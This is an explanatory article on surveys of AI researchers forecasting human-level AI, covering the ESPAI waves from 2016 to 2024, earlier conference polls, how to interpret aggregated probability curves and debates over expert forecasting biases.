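# Surveys of AI researchers on when human-level AI will arrive

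## What a timeline survey asks and how to read its answer

A timeline survey asks people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate when machines will reach a stated level of ability. The level of most interest is human-level AI, loosely the point at which machines can do whatever people can do, though surveys define it differently. Small groups of researchers answered such questions as early as the 1970s. Since 2016 the surveys have grown to hundreds and then thousands of respondents. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times among people who have published at leading machine learning venues.

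ESPAI results usually reach the public as a single year, which was 2047 for the 2023 survey. That year is shorthand and needs some explanation.

### Why ask researchers

An alternative to surveying researchers is to measure what AI systems can do and extrapolate the trend. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) did this for more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US Department of Labor catalog of work, using over 60,000 evaluations of the results by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends persist, success rates on most text-based tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030.

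That forecast shows its reasoning, and anyone can check it as new models come out. But it predicts something well short of human-level AI. The 2030 figure is for work of minimally sufficient quality, which is a lower bar than work better than a person's, and it covers only text-based tasks, which leaves out surgery and house wiring. The forecast also depends on whether recent trends will persist, which is most of what people disagree about, so it still requires judgment.

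More ambitious models try to date human-level AI directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the paper on the 2022 and 2023 waves of the ESPAI, lists the median dates that a 2023 review collected from several of them. A model that estimates the necessary computing power by comparison with the brain gave 2052. A model of whole brain emulation, or copying a brain in software, gave 2064. Two others gave dates after 2100, and one based on the rate of research insights gave a date after the year 3000. These figures have aged, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) places the central estimates of models driven by computing power in the 2030s. Still, when the dates lie a thousand years apart, the answer depends mostly on which model is chosen, and that choice is itself a matter of expert judgment.

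A timeline survey asks AI researchers directly for their judgment. Grace and colleagues argue that researchers are in a good position to make educated guesses because they know the technology and have watched it change. They concede that researchers are not experts in forecasting and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect how fast AI develops. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about the future. Trustworthy quantitative models would be better, she writes, but without them the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding. She treats the survey's numbers as rough estimates, and her argument is not evidence that its dates are accurate.

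### One respondent's answer

The ESPAI collects probabilities because a single year would leave out how sure the respondent is. Suppose a respondent named Ruth fills in the questionnaire in 2023. She gives a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives within 10 years, a 50% chance within 30 years and a 90% chance within 100 years. Her answer consists only of these three pairs of a year and a probability.

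On a chart with years along the bottom and probabilities up the side, a smooth line through her three points is her *cumulative distribution*, which gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. The line never falls, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Subtracting the probability at one point from the probability at the next gives the probability she places on the event happening between those two years.

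| Period | Ruth's probability of arrival in the period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2033 | 10% | 1% |
| 2033 to 2053 | 40% | 2% |
| 2053 to 2123 | 40% | about 0.6% |
| After 2123, or never | 10% | |

Her *50% year* is the year in which the curve reaches one half, which is 2053. It is tempting to report this as "Ruth predicts human-level AI in 2053", but she predicts no such thing. She thinks arrival before 2053 exactly as likely as arrival later or never, and she gives any particular year only a percent or two. If she had to bet on one decade she would pick one before 2053, at least on any smooth reading of her answers, because the twenty years up to 2053 hold as much probability as the seventy years after. If someone asked her for the average wait instead, the figure would come out at more than 44 years, well past 2053, because the long tail pulls the average out. (This spreads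 the probability evenly within each period and counts everything after 2123 as a wait of just 100 years, so it errs on the short side.)

The 50% year also doesn't show how wide the curve is. A colleague of Ruth's might give 10% by 28 years, 50% by 30 years and 90% by 32 years. His 50% year is the same as hers, but he would be astonished if human-level AI arrived in 2036 or still hadn't arrived by 2060, whereas Ruth considers both plausible. An arrival in 2036 wouldn't prove Ruth wrong, since she gave it more than a 10% chance of happening by then. A single event is weak evidence about the quality of a forecast as spread out as hers.

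### Many answers, one curve

One way to combine respondents' forecasts is to average their curves. Suppose Iris expects human-level AI sooner than Ruth does, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, 80% within 30 and 95% within 100. The average of her and Ruth's probabilities is 30% at 10 years, 65% at 30 and 92.5% at 100. This average curve is the *aggregate forecast* of a two-person survey. If its points are joined by straight lines, the curve reaches 50% in about 2044, a year that neither woman named.

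AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability, then takes the mean of all the curves. The widely quoted 2047 is the year when the mean curve from the 2023 wave reaches 50%. The same curve reaches 10% by 2027, so the respondents as a group gave about a one in ten chance of arrival within about four years of answering, which the 2047 figure alone doesn't show.

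Individual answers scatter widely around the mean curve, so it does not represent a consensus. A larger sample doesn't reduce that scatter. When Grace and colleagues charted the aggregate forecasts for 2022 and 2023, the band of statistical uncertainty was narrower around the 2023 curve. They explain that this was because more people had answered, which made the estimate of the average more precise, and not because respondents agreed more. Katja Grace writes in the FAQ that if the researchers' predictions differ this much, individual researchers must on average be fairly inaccurate. The scatter alone doesn't show whether their combined judgment is accurate.

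### What the respondents are dating

What a forecast means depends on how the survey defines the event. The main event in the ESPAI is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which the questionnaire defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that outperformed people at 99% of tasks would not meet this demanding standard, and neither would one that matched the best surgeons but cost twice as much. The questionnaire exempts only tasks in which being human is itself the advantage, and gives serving on a jury as an example.

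Respondents read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so they should estimate when machines will be able to do the work and ignore how long employers, hospitals or regulators would take to let them. Someone could consistently expect HLMI in 2045 and expect most people still to have jobs in 2060. Some readers of the survey overlook this instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, for instance, describes the ESPAI's companion question about occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although that question includes the same instruction.

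It is less clear how close to existing a machine must be to count as feasible. For narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, AI Impacts counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year if it chose to. The HLMI question has no such threshold, so respondents have to choose their own.

The questionnaire also tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their answers are conditional on that. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a one in five chance that a war or other catastrophe will halt research and prevent HLMI before 2053. Her 50% by 2053 applies only to the other four chances in five, so her overall probability is 40%. Because the published forecast leaves out such catastrophes, it should be somewhat earlier than respondents actually expect, and the gap depends on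 how likely they think a catastrophe is. It is also unclear whether a deliberate political halt to AI research would count as a "major negative disruption", so some respondents may ignore that possibility while others account for it in their dates.

### The questionnaire

AI Impacts' overview of its survey series, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that researchers in the latest wave answered in December 2024 and that the results came out only in September 2026. AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical throughout, so changes in the answers are unlikely to come from changes in wording. It also tried out questions on test respondents, who said aloud what they took each one to mean.

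The questionnaire takes about a quarter of an hour, and no respondent sees all of it. To fit in more questions, AI Impacts puts most of them to only a random share of respondents, between 5% and 50%. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the question about HLMI, and 774 others answered one about the *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent also saw four of 39 narrower tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates.

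Every question about timing asks for three year-probability pairs, in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents are given the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and fill in the years, as Ruth did. In the fixed-years framing, they are given the years and fill in the probabilities. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI. Half of the respondents get each format, again at random, and each person keeps the same one throughout to limit confusion.

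The random assignment saves time and also makes it possible to test whether the way a question is asked affects the answers. Because chance decides who sees which version of a question, the groups should hold much the same opinions on average. If their answers differ by more than sampling noise would produce, the cause must be something about the questions, such as their wording, their format or what came just before them.

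In the 2023 wave, the 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, about 70 years later. This is very odd, because HLMI concerns all tasks and FAOL concerns all occupations. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, or come close. The gap remained in the 2024 wave, for which Portfolio gives 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for it.

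## Surveys before 2016

The 2016 ESPAI was the first survey with a large sample. Earlier evidence on what researchers expected comes from a handful of small polls, most of them taken at conferences. Each had its own definition of human-level AI, so their forecast dates cannot be used to track how expectations changed over time.

### A poll from 1972

The oldest known survey dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence "at adult human level". Michie wrote that nobody yet had an objective basis for such forecasts, so he could only record samples of opinion. He printed the answers as a graph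 and explained almost nothing about the method. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom (2016) converted the graph to numbers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*: 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty years, 19 for fifty years and 25 for more than fifty. They label these as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably head counts. If so, 29% of respondents expected human-level AI within twenty years, 31% chose fifty years and 40% chose longer. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, but the poll seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so respondents whose estimates fell in that range had to round.

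These answers don't fit early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of them had not yet turned out to be wrong. Fifty years have since passed, so now only the answers of more than fifty years could still be right.

The poll also included a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few overwhelming.

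### Surveys at conferences

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the summer workshop there that gave the field its name. The audience included every living participant of that workshop, other prominent researchers and graduate students. In one of several multiple-choice questions, they voted on the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". The organizers did not publish the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who did.

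*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of people at the 2009 conference on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). A minority of researchers had adopted that label for work that pursues general AI directly, while most of the field worked on specific problems. Twenty-one people answered, on paper and under their own names. The survey asked about several milestones, including the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, a school exam for nine-year-olds, and research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

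Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, summarize the median answers. Respondents gave all three milestones a 10% chance by 2020. They gave a 50% chance by 2030 for the school exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for the Nobel-level research. They gave a 90% chance by 2075 for the exam and the Turing test, and by 2100 for the research.

Individual respondents disagreed about the order of the milestones, even though those medians suggest an agreed sequence. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, they agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones. When asked how their dates would change if the field received $100 billion in funding (or $1 billion, for some respondents, because of a typo), they moved them by only a few years. Perhaps they thought the field was short of ideas more than money, or didn't think very hard about the hypothetical.

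In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom polled attendees at a conference on machine intelligence held by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford. They collected 35 questionnaires, from about 41% of attendees. They defined human-level AI as a machine that can substitute for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks, including those requiring scientific creativity, common sense, or social skills". The median estimates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. For the 50% date, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people thought human-level AI would never arrive.

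Sandberg and Bostrom's survey asked whether IBM's computer Watson would beat the human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy* in a match due within a month. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5% chance, and Watson won. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey an informal poll of "an already self-selected group" and advised readers to treat its results with great caution.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

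Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried to get beyond the single conference. In 2012 and 2013 they sent one short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups:

- *PT-AI* was the list of participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organized. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy.
- *AGI* was the audience of two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, on artificial general intelligence and on its risks. Most of them did technical work and believed that the field should return to general AI.
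- *EETN* was the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers.
- *TOP100* was the hundred most cited living authors in AI, according to the search engine Microsoft Academic Search. They were older than the average academic and worked mostly on technical AI.

The questionnaire introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence", which the ESPAI later used with a different meaning. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine able to do most human professions no worse than a typical person does. This standard is much lower than the ESPAI's, since a machine could meet it while failing at a large minority of professions, doing no better than an average accountant or nurse, and costing far more than either. Müller and Bostrom later admitted that they should have said what "most" meant, since it could mean most professions on a list or the professions that most people work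 in.

Müller and Bostrom first asked respondents to pick the research approaches that they thought would contribute most to human-level AI, to make them think about what it would require before estimating when it would arrive. Respondents then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The table gives each group's median answers.

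| Group | Answered | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The pooled results in the bottom row are a poor guide to the four groups above it. The AGI group answered at more than twice the rate of the most cited authors and supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and its 50% year, 2040, is also the pooled one. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The average of the four group medians, which counts each group equally, is 2047. Müller and Bostrom's summary gives even odds "around 2040-2050", a range that includes both the pooled year and this average.

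The form accepted any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the mean 50% year out to 2081, so the median describes the typical respondent better. Respondents could also tick "never", and 28 did for the 90% year. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the medians. Counting them as later than any named year would make the median 90% year somewhat later than 2075.

Müller and Bostrom next asked respondents to suppose that such a machine exists and to estimate the chance of *superintelligence* within two years and within thirty. They use the term for machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. Finally, they asked about the long-run effect on humanity. On average, respondents gave a 52% chance to a good or extremely good outcome and 31% to a bad or extremely bad one, including 18%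 for "existential catastrophe".

### Enthusiasts and the most cited

All of these surveys except the AI@50 vote and Michie's poll drew heavily on people who already cared about general AI. Researchers who have built a career on general AI have reasons to think it is near, while those who think the idea is confused are unlikely to travel to an AGI conference. Müller and Bostrom's four groups can be compared to measure how much this matters, because the most cited authors were chosen for their citations, not their interest in the question.

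The two groups' dates differed modestly. The most cited authors put a 10% chance of human-level AI two years later than the AGI group did, a 50% chance ten years later and a 90% chance five years later. Individual answers within each group varied far more than that.

The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow high-level machine intelligence. The median AGI respondent gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of it, while the median among the most cited authors was 50%. The average probability given to existential catastrophe was 24% in the AGI group and 8% among the most cited. In the AGI group, 46% selected whole brain emulation as one of the approaches that would contribute most, while none of the most cited authors did. The predicted dates therefore differed fairly little between the groups, but the 75% figure for superintelligence depended heavily on who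 was in the sample.

This comparison is limited because 71 of the hundred most cited authors did not answer. The invitation said that Bostrom would use the results in a book called *Superintelligence*, which may have put off people who found the subject silly. One of the invited PT-AI speakers, the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To learn what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the most cited, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most cited group gave earlier dates than that group's median, and the PT-AI participant gave a later 50% year than the PT-AI median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect later dates, but three replies are too few to dispel it.

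The AI@50 vote gives some reason to keep worrying about nonresponse bias in the 2013 survey. Four in five AI@50 voters chose more than fifty years or never, whereas the most cited researchers surveyed in 2013 gave even odds of human-level AI within 37 years. The questions differed, and AI@50's "every other aspect of human intelligence" is a higher bar than the ability to do most professions. But a handset vote in a lecture hall also includes people who would ignore an emailed questionnaire.

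### Public predictions and the question of expertise

People also make predictions about AI outside surveys, in books, articles and interviews. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed a database of such predictions going back to 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) had assembled. Of its 257 predictions, 95 gave a timeline. Stuart Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range.

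Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be poor at predicting human-level AI, because research on expert judgment finds that people predict well when they get quick feedback on their guesses, and nobody who predicts human-level AI has had any. The data seemed to support this. Predictions fifty years apart were common. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell between 16 and 25 years after they were made, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The two sets were so similar that Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise added anything.

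That comparison was based on a spreadsheet error. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, the database had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had a column for how the person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently counted the 62 predictions with that entry as expert predictions and the other 33 as non-expert predictions. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were therefore in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake.

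Armstrong recounted the predictions with forecasters properly sorted into four groups, and found that 54% of AGI researchers' predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version that removes duplicates and survey results, leaving 65 of the 95 predictions. Among statements made since 2000, the median year was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This 18-year gap is in the same direction as the ten-year gap in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but it comes from only 13 AGI researchers and 16 others. These results remove the evidence that AI researchers predict just like amateurs, though they don't show that the researchers are right.

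AI Impacts also compared the public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys' median dates were roughly a decade later. People with a surprising prediction are more likely to publicize it, so the early surveys, despite their faults, were probably less skewed than a collection of quotations.

### The forecaster's lifetime

One popular explanation for AI predictions is that people expect human-level AI to arrive shortly before the end of their own lives. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law, partly after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes. She had collected public predictions of when minds would be uploaded into computers and found that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy. Her data no longer exist, and Kelly conceded in *The Maes-Garreau Point* that he had not checked many other predictions.

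The Maes-Garreau law does not seem to hold for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the expected end of that person's life. If people tended to predict that human-level AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, older predictors would give much shorter waits than younger ones, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (-0.017). AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that Maes might still have been right about uploading, because an uploaded mind might escape death, which gives people a motive to hope that uploading arrives in time, while human-level AI does not directly save anyone.

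### Always the same distance away

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, since about a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. They suspected that predictors chose such dates to make their work sound relevant without the risk of being proved wrong during their current careers. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala thought the newer ones probably shared the same flaws.

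AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows that the argument from failed predictions doesn't work. By 2012, a 1990 prediction of AI within ten years had failed, but a 1990 prediction of AI within fifty years could not have. Failed predictions are therefore mostly short-range, whatever timelines people tended to predict. If they still resemble the full set of predictions, the newer predictions must include fewer long-range ones than the older predictions did, which means the two groups followed different patterns.

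Predictions from before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far ahead, with differences small enough to be chance. But the six predictions from before 1980 were all less than thirty years ahead, sooner than later ones tend to be. Most of the collection also dates from a span of about twenty years, which is a short period for testing whether the distance has always been the same. AI Impacts considers the evidence weak that people choose a fixed distance because it suits them.

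Even if forecasts always put human-level AI the same number of years away, that would not prove that forecasters ignore the evidence. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, however many years have already passed without it. The chance that it has still not arrived after *n* years is 0.97^*n*, which drops below one half at about 23 years. In 1990 she would give even odds of it arriving within 23 years, and in 2010 she could consistently say the same. Her unchanged answer does suggest that nothing she learned in between changed her mind, which counts somewhat against her forecast if the field changed a lot in those years.

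The surveys fit the joke less well than the public statements do. The median forecast for human-level AI was 50 years away in Michie's poll and 39 years away in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 survey, which defined it differently. At the 2009 AGI conference, the median forecast for passing the Turing test was 31 years away. Among the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median forecast for human-level AI was 37 years away. Because the definitions and the respondents changed each time, these figures can't show whether the predicted date recedes as time passes. Testing that requires asking the same kind of people the same question in different years. Müller and Bostrom suggested repeating their exact questionnaire to do this, but the ESPAI adopted a stricter definition in 2016 and so began a new series.

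## The four waves of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts has asked researchers about HLMI four times in eight years, often enough to show a trend. Each time it invited people who had published at the chosen venues in the previous year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 results, and the paper by Grace and colleagues reported those for 2022 and 2023. Portfolio reported the 2024 figures in the table.

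| Answers collected | Venues | Invited | Answered | 10% year for HLMI | 50% year for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| June 12 to August 3, 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,300 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 |
| October 5 to 24, 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | more than 20,000 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | the same six | 19,874 | 2,052, of which 1,580 counted | not given | 2042 |

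NeurIPS and ICML are large annual conferences on machine learning. In 2023 AI Impacts added ICLR, another such conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more broadly; and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR).

The 2022 invitation figure is an estimate based on the 738 respondents and 17% response rate that Grace and colleagues report. For 2023, they mention an invitation list of more than 20,000 people but also say that the respondents were 15% of those contacted, which implies about 18,500 people. The difference is probably due to invitations that never reached anyone. In 2024, AI Impacts invited some people by mistake and dropped their replies before the analysis. The 2024 wave had fewer respondents than the 2,778 that AI Impacts lists for 2023, although its announcement calls the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

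The 2042 date reached the news in September 2026, but it takes no account of anything that happened in AI after December 2024.

### 2059 or 2060

Published figures for the 2022 wave differ by a year. Grace and colleagues give 2060, while Portfolio gives 2059. Elsewhere in their paper, Grace and colleagues also state the 2022 forecast as a wait of 37 years, which implies 2059.

The published results don't explain the mismatch between 2059 and 2060, but rounding could produce it. Respondents answered in mid-2022, so a wait of about 37.5 years would end around the start of 2060. Rounding the wait down to 37 years and adding it to 2022 gives 2059. The choice makes little difference, since the drop to 2047 is 13 years from 2060 and 12 years from 2059.

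The choice of version matters for the change between 2016 and 2022, which is either one year or two. The versions differ on one of the endpoints by about as much as the change itself, so the change is best read as no change.

### How to read a shift

Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast's 50% year moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Eight years also passed between the two surveys, so the time from the survey to the 50% year fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18.

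On average, each year that passed brought the forecast date for HLMI more than three years closer. If opinion had not changed, the date would have stayed at 2061, and the passage of time alone would have shortened the distance to 37 years. If researchers had always placed HLMI the same distance away, the date would have moved to 2069.

The forecast date moved less evenly than that average suggests. It hardly changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months or so before the 2023 survey and another five in the fourteen months before the 2024 one. The time between each survey and its forecast date fell from 45 years to 38, then 24, then 18.

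Every year without HLMI should push the 50% year slightly later, so even an unchanged date can reflect a change in researchers' views. In the 2023 forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without HLMI and researchers have learned nothing else, their new 50% year should be the year when the old forecast reached 55% (the eliminated 10% plus half of the remaining 90%), which is somewhat later than 2047. Respondents in later waves had seen several years pass without HLMI, yet the aggregate date still moved earlier, so something must have more than offset this effect.

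The size of a shift also depends on which part of the curve one looks at. Between 2022 and 2023 the 10% year moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027, which might suggest that researchers revised their views of the distant future and left the near future alone. But the wait for a 10% chance was short to begin with. It went from seven years to four, while the wait for a 50% chance went from 38 to 24. Both shrank by roughly two fifths, so the whole lower half of the curve seems to have moved in much the same proportion. (With waits rounded to whole years, this comparison is rough.)

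Extrapolating the trend in the 50% year is a poor way to forecast HLMI. If that year kept moving earlier at its average pace from 2016 to 2024, it would equal the current year in about 2029. But the average depends almost entirely on the two most recent intervals, and the pace was much slower in the second than in the first. It is also odd to rely on the respondents' judgment while assuming that it will keep shifting in a predictable direction. A respondent who expected to give an earlier date next year, whatever happened in between, would have good reason to give that date now.

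### Could the 13-year drop be chance?

Different people answer each wave, so the forecast date would move a little even if opinion in the field did not change. Grace and colleagues tested whether this could explain the drop between 2022 and 2023. They compared how many years the 2022 and 2023 respondents gave for a 50% chance of HLMI, using only those who had the fixed-probabilities framing. These respondents state the number directly, whereas in the fixed-years framing it usually has to be estimated from a fitted curve.

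A few very late answers can distort an ordinary average, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's poll, so Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers in each group and compares the averages of the rest. For example, if five people predict waits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 1,000 years, the ordinary average is 220 years. Without the lowest and highest answers, the average is 30 years.

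The test gave a p-value of .0001, meaning that if typical opinion had been the same in both years, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 10,000. The drop in the FAOL forecast was also statistically significant (p = .0052).

So chance is a very poor explanation for the drop, but the test doesn't show that the true drop is 13 years. The test compares typical answers within one framing, while the 13-year figure compares two mean curves built from both framings.

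The larger sample in 2023 also explains the narrower 95% confidence band around that year's mean curve. The band's width shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, so a sample about four times as large should give a band about half as wide, even if researchers disagree as much as before.

### Could it be the new venues?

Yuen's test can't distinguish a change of opinion from a change in who was surveyed. AI Impacts surveyed authors from two venues, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2022 and from six in 2023. Adding the four venues would have made the forecast date earlier if their authors expected HLMI sooner than NeurIPS and ICML authors did.

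Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had opinions very similar to those of the full sample. They also report that respondents from the original venues and the new ones had similar opinions. The first comparison is less informative, because any group that makes up 58% of a sample will resemble the whole to some extent.

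The new venues could explain the whole change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys only if the two groups of respondents differed widely. Suppose, for illustration, that the 2022 curve stood at 40% in 2047, the year in which the 2023 curve reached 50%. If NeurIPS and ICML authors had not changed their minds, they would still average 40% in the 2023 survey, and the other 42% of respondents would have to average about 64% to bring the whole sample up to 50%. Grace and colleagues described the two groups as similar, which they would hardly have done if the groups were 24 percentage points apart.

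The makeup of the sample could have changed in two other ways, but neither looks large enough to produce a 13-year drop. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, so a larger share of Asian-educated respondents would lower the date even if no one changed their mind. Respondents were also more likely to finish the questionnaire in 2023 (95%) than in 2022 (73%), which could distort the comparison if those who gave up in 2022 held unusual views. Grace and colleagues consider the two pools of participants similar, and in both years more than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it.

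They also point to a comparison that is biased against finding a drop. The fixed-years framing produces later dates than the other framing, yet the 2023 respondents who were given it put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the 2022 survey with both framings combined.

### A change of opinion

Chance and the new venues are largely ruled out, so the best explanation is that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner. This fits the events since the previous survey, a period that AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months" in its summary of the 2023 results. During that time, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, two open letters about the dangers of AI attracted many signatures and wide publicity, and governments around the world began to consider regulation.

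Forecasts also moved earlier on many other questions, which suggests the HLMI result was not a fluke of one question. Of the 32 narrower milestones in both surveys, 21 moved earlier, as did all four specific occupations in the questionnaire. The 50% year for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. According to AI Impacts' summary, researchers expected full automation of their own profession a quarter of a century sooner than they had in 2022, and the expected wait for a *New York Times* bestseller written by AI fell by more than half, to a date around 2030.

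The expected dates for the 32 milestones moved earlier by an average of only one year, compared with 13 years for human-level AI. Respondents already expected most of the milestones within ten years, so those dates had much less room to fall. A modest change in beliefs about the pace of progress can move a distant date by a decade and a near one by a few months.

The survey also asked respondents whether progress in the area where they had worked longest was faster in the first or the second half of their time there. The share choosing the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. If researchers had moved their HLMI dates because their own areas had suddenly sped up, one might expect a bigger rise between 2022 and 2023. But the question compares two halves of a career, and one remarkable year makes little difference for someone who has been in the field for twenty. Perhaps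 many of them were reacting to progress outside their own area, particularly in language models.

Another question in the survey allows a rough check on the 2023 date. Respondents estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their area had come since they started working in it. If an area had come a third of the way in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same speed. Grace and colleagues made this calculation for each respondent, ignoring any acceleration, and the median was 19 years. The direct question about HLMI had given 24. The two figures are not quite comparable, because human-level performance is easier to reach in one area than in all of them, but the direct answer does not look wildly inconsistent with what researchers thought about progress in their own work.

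It is harder to say what changed their minds. Researchers may have tried ChatGPT and found it more capable than they had thought possible. They may also have heard respected colleagues publicly describe human-level AI as a near prospect, and either learned from their reasons or become less embarrassed to name an early date. All of this happened between the same two surveys, so the timing alone can't separate these influences. The new forecast reflects far more separate judgments, and so deserves more trust, if thousands of people each revised their view after examining the systems than if they mostly followed a few prominent colleagues.

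The ESPAI doesn't show individuals changing their minds, because AI Impacts draws up a new list of authors for each wave instead of following the same people. Forecasts could have shifted because newcomers who predicted early dates replaced older researchers who predicted late ones. This is unlikely to explain the 2023 drop. The people invited that year had published in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so almost none of them can have entered the field because of it. Turnover could well have played a larger part over the whole period from 2016 to 2024.

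### The further drop in 2024

The 2024 wave showed that by December of that year the forecast date had moved another five years earlier, to 2042. This is some evidence that the 2023 result was not just a passing reaction to the excitement over ChatGPT, since the date should then have drifted back toward 2060.

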